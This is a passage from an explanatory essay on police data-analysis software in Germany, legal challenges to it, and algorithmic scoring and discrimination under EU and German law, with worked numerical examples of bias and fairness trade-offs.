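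Supporters also reply that trained officers review the results and that the software doesn't make arrests. Review can help a lot. In the example with a million people, a second check that is just as accurate and fully independent would reduce the 9,999 false suspects to about 100 while keeping 98 of the offenders. But an officer who looks at the same records is not an independent check. If the police have recorded some groups more often than others, the records will skew both the software's results and the officer's judgment. A person who never learns of the analysis also can't point out the mistake.

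### New laws since the judgment

On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister Joachim Herrmann promised that the state's police law would take full account of it, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). The GFF believes Bavaria broke this promise. In July 2025 it filed a constitutional complaint against the state's platform VeRA, which also runs on Gotham. The GFF objects that Bavarian police may use the software before any danger exists and without clear limits on how it analyses the data. DW quotes Görlitz as saying that anyone who reports a crime, is the victim of one or is merely in the wrong place at the wrong time can attract police attention.

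The Court had not decided the case by late 2026. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* also lists a pending June 2024 complaint against Hesse's revised law, which the GFF believes leaves essential rules to the police. North Rhine-Westphalia extensively amended its law in late 2025, and in February 2026 the Court declined to hear the GFF's complaint, so the police there may still use Gotham. Baden-Württemberg and Saxony-Anhalt have also drafted laws. Hesse's Palantir licence is due to end in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026).

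The federal government wants similar powers for the BKA, the Federal Police and criminal investigators, in a package that the GFF's year-end appeal for donations still described as planned. *Überwachungs-Software Palantir* (Joswig 2026) reports that interior minister Alexander Dobrindt has kept the option of using Palantir open, although security experts advise against it. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) criticises the draft rules for criminal investigations for setting thresholds too low and not requiring a judge's approval. According to *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach 2026), the bills for the two federal police forces leave open how people will control the software and how those affected can defend themselves in court.

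Changing the supplier would not answer these objections. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the police seriously intrude on people's rights as soon as they merge the data of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool, before anyone runs a search. He considers the lack of time limits and minimum conditions for storage enough to make the existing powers unconstitutional. The Court has not gone that far, but it has described in detail how legislatures can make an analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases it includes. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it incomprehensible that legislatures have made so little use of these options.

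Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's traits or likely behaviour) or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Act's preamble bases this ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have actually done. EU legislators have thus applied the principle well before any criminal charge, much as Blount proposes, but as a reason to regulate software rather than as a right that a suspect can invoke at trial.

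The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. It does not cover forecasts about places or software that helps officers assess a person's involvement in a crime from objective and verifiable facts. A platform like hessenDATA, which mostly starts from the facts of a case, will usually fall outside it. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that such tools regularly count as high-risk AI under the Act, which means that the police may use them if they meet additional requirements. The ban would catch a program that named Lena as a future offender from her age, address and debts alone. If the program also used her recorded contact with a suspect, the police could argue that it no longer relied solely on profiling, and a court would have to decide whether one phone call is enough.

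## Scoring and discrimination by algorithm

Banks, insurers, employers and welfare offices also rate people by features such as age, address and debts, usually without suspecting them of anything. Scoring expresses a prediction about a person as a number. In *Super-Scoring*, Gapski and Packard (2021) treat scoring as a social technology because a score can influence people's behaviour as well as assess it.

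Moini imagined an extreme form of algorithmic scoring in *Der Würfel*, where predictability has become society's greatest asset. There is no readily available statement by him on real scores in credit, insurance, hiring or welfare, or on a real case of algorithmic discrimination. The best guide to his position is the fundamental rights he campaigns for. The GFF deals with discrimination as an organisation, and its *Publikationen* list includes a 2026 statement on a bill to amend Germany's anti-discrimination act and a position paper on a draft law on AI in migration offices.

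### What can be wrong with a score

Lena, the customer who lost the option to pay by invoice, could complain that the shop judged her by what 80 strangers did. Like Solove, the philosopher Carissa Véliz objects to such judgments. In a *Wired* essay summarised by NAB Amplify, she argues that respecting people includes acknowledging that they can change. But nobody can lend money without some guess about the future, and a bank manager who trusts civil servants more than actors is also judging people by their group. So this complaint can't rule out all scores, though it is much stronger where more is at stake than an invoice. Flat hunters without a report from the credit agency SCHUFA don't even get a viewing, so they hardly supply one voluntarily, as a speaker points out in a podcast from bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education.

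Lena might also suspect discrimination. The shop never asked about her origin, but it used her postcode, which can act as a proxy for origin if people of one origin live mostly in a few postcodes. Deleting origin from the records therefore does not solve the problem. Niekrenz (2024) mentions successful workplace litigation over Deliveroo, a delivery service that automated the allocation of orders to its riders. A court in Bologna found in 2020 that the company's ranking penalised late cancellations regardless of the reason. This seemingly neutral rule put riders who went on strike at a disadvantage.

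Finally, Lena may never find out, because she sees a payment page without an invoice option and has no reason to think other customers see a different one. Ferris and Lyall (2025), in *Neue Technik, alte Ungerechtigkeit*, make this complaint about police forecasting in four European countries, where people don't know about the systems and so can't challenge the results. Publishing the formula would answer this complaint, but the shop would still judge Lena by other people's behaviour and could still use a proxy.

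### Two districts with the same crime

Discrimination can also enter through the records. In an invented example, two districts each have 1,000 people and 50 offences a year. The police have 30 patrols and, out of habit, send 20 to the northern district and 10 to the southern one. Each patrol detects 2% of the offences in its district.

1. In the north the police detect 40% of the offences, or 20. In the south they detect 20%, or 10.
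2. Software reads the records, finds twice as much crime in the north, and recommends twice as many patrols there.
3. The police again send 20 patrols north and 10 south, and next year's records again show 20 offences against 10.

The forecast looks right every year, although the districts are exactly alike. An offender in the north is twice as likely to end up in the records. Any later system that uses a criminal record as a feature will therefore rate northerners as a higher risk.

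Experts quoted in Science Media Center's *Genauigkeit von Algorithmen bei Vorhersage für Risiko von Rückfallkriminalität* warn that forecasts of reoffending can even multiply existing prejudice. In the example, this happens if the police send all 30 patrols to the north, the district with the most recorded crime. They then detect 30 offences there and none in the south. If they split the patrols equally for a year, they would record 15 offences in each district and discover the mistake.

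The loop depends on offences that the police find by looking for them, such as drug possession. It is much weaker for burglary, the main subject of German place-based forecasting, because victims report burglaries wherever the patrols are. So the example is a good argument against forecasting drug crime from arrests, but not against every crime map.

### Austria's model of job seekers' chances

In 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, presented a statistical model that estimated how likely each job seeker was to find work. TAB (2020), the German parliament's office of technology assessment, used it as a case study. The model rated prospects as high for people with at least a 66% chance of working for three months within the next seven, and low for those with less than a 25% chance of working for six months within two years. The AMS planned to concentrate its expensive training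 on the group in between.

Doris Allhutter and colleagues (2020) reproduced one version of the formula in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. It deducted 0.14 points for being a woman and another 0.15 if she had care duties, but nothing for a man with care duties. The points are on a logarithmic scale. Converted into probabilities, they mean that if a man had a 50% chance, a woman with the same record would have about 47%, or 43% if she also had care duties.

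The AMS could reply that employers, not the model, treat women worse, and that an accurate forecast has to include this. It could add that the deduction moves some women from the high group into the middle one, where they get more help. Both points are fair, but the deduction also moves other women from the middle group into the low one. If they lose their training as a result, their chances get worse and the next set of data will confirm the forecast. An accurate description of discrimination can therefore prolong it, depending on how the agency uses the forecast. The Austrian data protection authority stopped the planned rollout in August 2020, and years of litigation followed.

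In early 2024 the AMS launched a careers chatbot. Niekrenz reports that it suggested subjects such as information technology to men with excellent school-leaving grades, and gender studies and philosophy to women with the same grades. This time there was no explicit deduction for women that someone could find and delete.

### Whether people do better

Defenders of scoring can point out that human officials are biased too. Ferris and Lyall want to ban predictive police systems, but their report contains a lot of evidence of human bias. French police are 20 times as likely to stop young men they perceive as Black or Arab as to stop anyone else, according to the country's rights ombudsman. A Belgian study found that courts convicted defendants with Muslim-sounding names more often than those with Belgian-sounding names, all else being equal. One Belgian officer admitted to Amnesty International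 that he used ethnic profiling and did not know how else to do his job.

Software is also easier to test than a judge, whose decision nobody can rerun with a different name on the file. An auditor can change "woman" to "man" in a model's input and compare the results. Outsiders can sometimes test a system without the company's help. In a 2024 article for the Swiss commission on women's issues (EKF), Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch describes an experiment in which Facebook showed a job advertisement for truck drivers mostly to men and one for childcare mostly to women. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2020 that 4,864 men and 386 women saw the truck drivers' advertisement in the German test, although the researchers had not asked Facebook to target either sex. Moira Daviet argues in AlgorithmWatch CH's *Algorithmic discrimination in the world of work* that methods exist to counteract discrimination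 in hiring software.

A blog post from the Berlin internet institute HIIG raises the possibility that scores based on unconventional data could make more people eligible for credit, including some whom banks used to ignore, such as those with no history of loans. The law professor Katja Langenbucher discusses such scoring models on the podcast of the digitalisation research centre ZEVEDI. The podcast's summary warns that the models seem to discriminate systematically against disadvantaged groups and that loan sharks can profit.

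The best reply to the defenders is that a customer who meets a prejudiced clerk can try another bank, but a customer with a wrong score will be refused everywhere if every bank buys the same score. This could affect many people, since SCHUFA holds data on almost 70 million. On the other hand, a company can correct a central model for everyone at once, which it can't do with thousands of clerks.

In practice the correction may fail. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, 2025) describes a model the city built to select welfare applications for investigation. Tests showed that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live trial, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city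 gave it up. The audits worked well in that officials knew what was wrong and stopped, but they did not produce a fair model.

Many laws rely on a human reviewer to catch such errors, but recent experiments suggest that people often follow biased advice. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), working for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job applicants. Participants chose white and non-white applicants equally often without AI advice, but when the advice was strongly biased, they followed it up to 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations,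 so preparation can help somewhat.

These were simulated decisions, and a loan officer who had time and the full file, and who could phone the customer, might do better. Still, a rule that only requires a human to approve the result probably won't remove much discrimination. Reviewers need information the software lacked, and employers who let them disagree with the software.

### What European and German law already provides

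The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. SCHUFA used to argue that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this on 7 December 2023, in the case of a woman who had failed to get a loan. The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in her legal protection, since the bank can't explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to. A commentary in taz welcomed the ruling as a limit on the power of an opaque system that shuts people out of economic life.

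Companies may still make automated decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if a statute with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, the customer can demand that a human review the case and can contest the result.

On 27 February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of which personal data were used in the check and how. A complicated formula is not enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result may be. Lena's shop, for example, could tell her that she would have received an invoice for a basket under €300. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must show the information to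 the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The EU approved the AI Act in May 2024 (Reichel 2024, in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*), and the Act's ban on some social scoring has applied since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. It binds companies as well as the state. The Cube would probably break the ban, because income under it depends on data from every part of life. An ordinary credit score based on unpaid bills does not break it, and the Act classes most credit scoring as high-risk rather than banning it.

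German anti-discrimination law is weaker on this point. The General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) prohibits discrimination by traits such as ethnic origin, sex and age in employment and many consumer contracts. It also covers neutral criteria that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good reason, so it can cover proxies for those traits. But it was written for people who notice that someone has treated them badly. Under the version that the 2026 bill would amend, they have two months to claim compensation and must first produce evidence that suggests discrimination, and Lena has no access to such evidence.

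In *Automatisch benachteiligt* (2023), a legal opinion for the federal anti-discrimination agency, Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Emanuel Towfigh recommended rights to information about the software, a lighter burden of proof, and a right for associations to sue. These changes would help Lena more than a longer deadline for a claim she doesn't know she has. According to Rohrbach, the separate plans for police data analysis also leave protection against discrimination unresolved.

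### The rights proposed by "Jeder Mensch"

Moini campaigns for additions to the EU's Charter that would go further. Struckmeyer interviewed him in *Jeder Mensch* as a co-organiser of the initiative, which holds that Europe's constitutions have gaps, including on the power of algorithms. Two of the six proposed articles concern software, and these are probably the two he helped to word.

In the English text of WeMove Europe's *For New Fundamental Rights in Europe*, Article 2 grants a right to digital self-determination and adds that "excessive profiling or the manipulation of people is forbidden". Article 3 requires that a human being take major decisions. The English version also gives people a right "to know that" algorithms imposed on them are transparent, verifiable and fair. The German wording that Jährig quotes is stronger because it gives people a right to have burdensome algorithms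 actually be transparent, verifiable and fair.

Article 3 would remove the exceptions in existing law. Even if a mortgage applicant had ticked a consent box, a bank could no longer let software alone refuse the application. The right to transparency would also cover software that only advises an official, whereas data protection law focuses on results that largely determine the decision. Because the Charter ranks above ordinary EU legislation, a majority in the European Parliament could not weaken the right in the next reform. Article 6 would let anyone sue in the European courts over systematic violations of the Charter, which individuals can rarely do directly today.

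Like Germany's fundamental rights, however, the Charter mainly binds public authorities, so Lena would gain little against her shop unless legislators or judges extended the right to companies. *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights* discusses this proposal alongside another that expressly includes internet platforms and other private bodies. In 2022 Moini told Jährig that the EU was close to a constitutional convention, where the initiative would try to introduce its proposed rights, but the member states have not convened one.

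The hardest word in Article 3 is "fair". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank rates 1,000 applicants from each of two groups as high or low risk. In both groups, 20% of those rated high risk would default, compared with 5% of those rated low risk. The bank rates 500 people in group A and 200 in group B as high risk, and refuses all 700.

- In group A, 875 applicants would have repaid, and the bank refuses 400 of them, or 46%.
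- In group B, 920 would have repaid, and the bank refuses 160 of them, or 17%.

The bank can correctly say that it treats equal risks equally, even though a reliable applicant from group A is far more likely to be refused than a reliable applicant from group B. As long as the groups default at different rates, no imperfect score can satisfy both the bank and the applicant. Article 3 does not settle which claim should prevail, so judges would have to decide, unless parliaments did so first for each kind of score.
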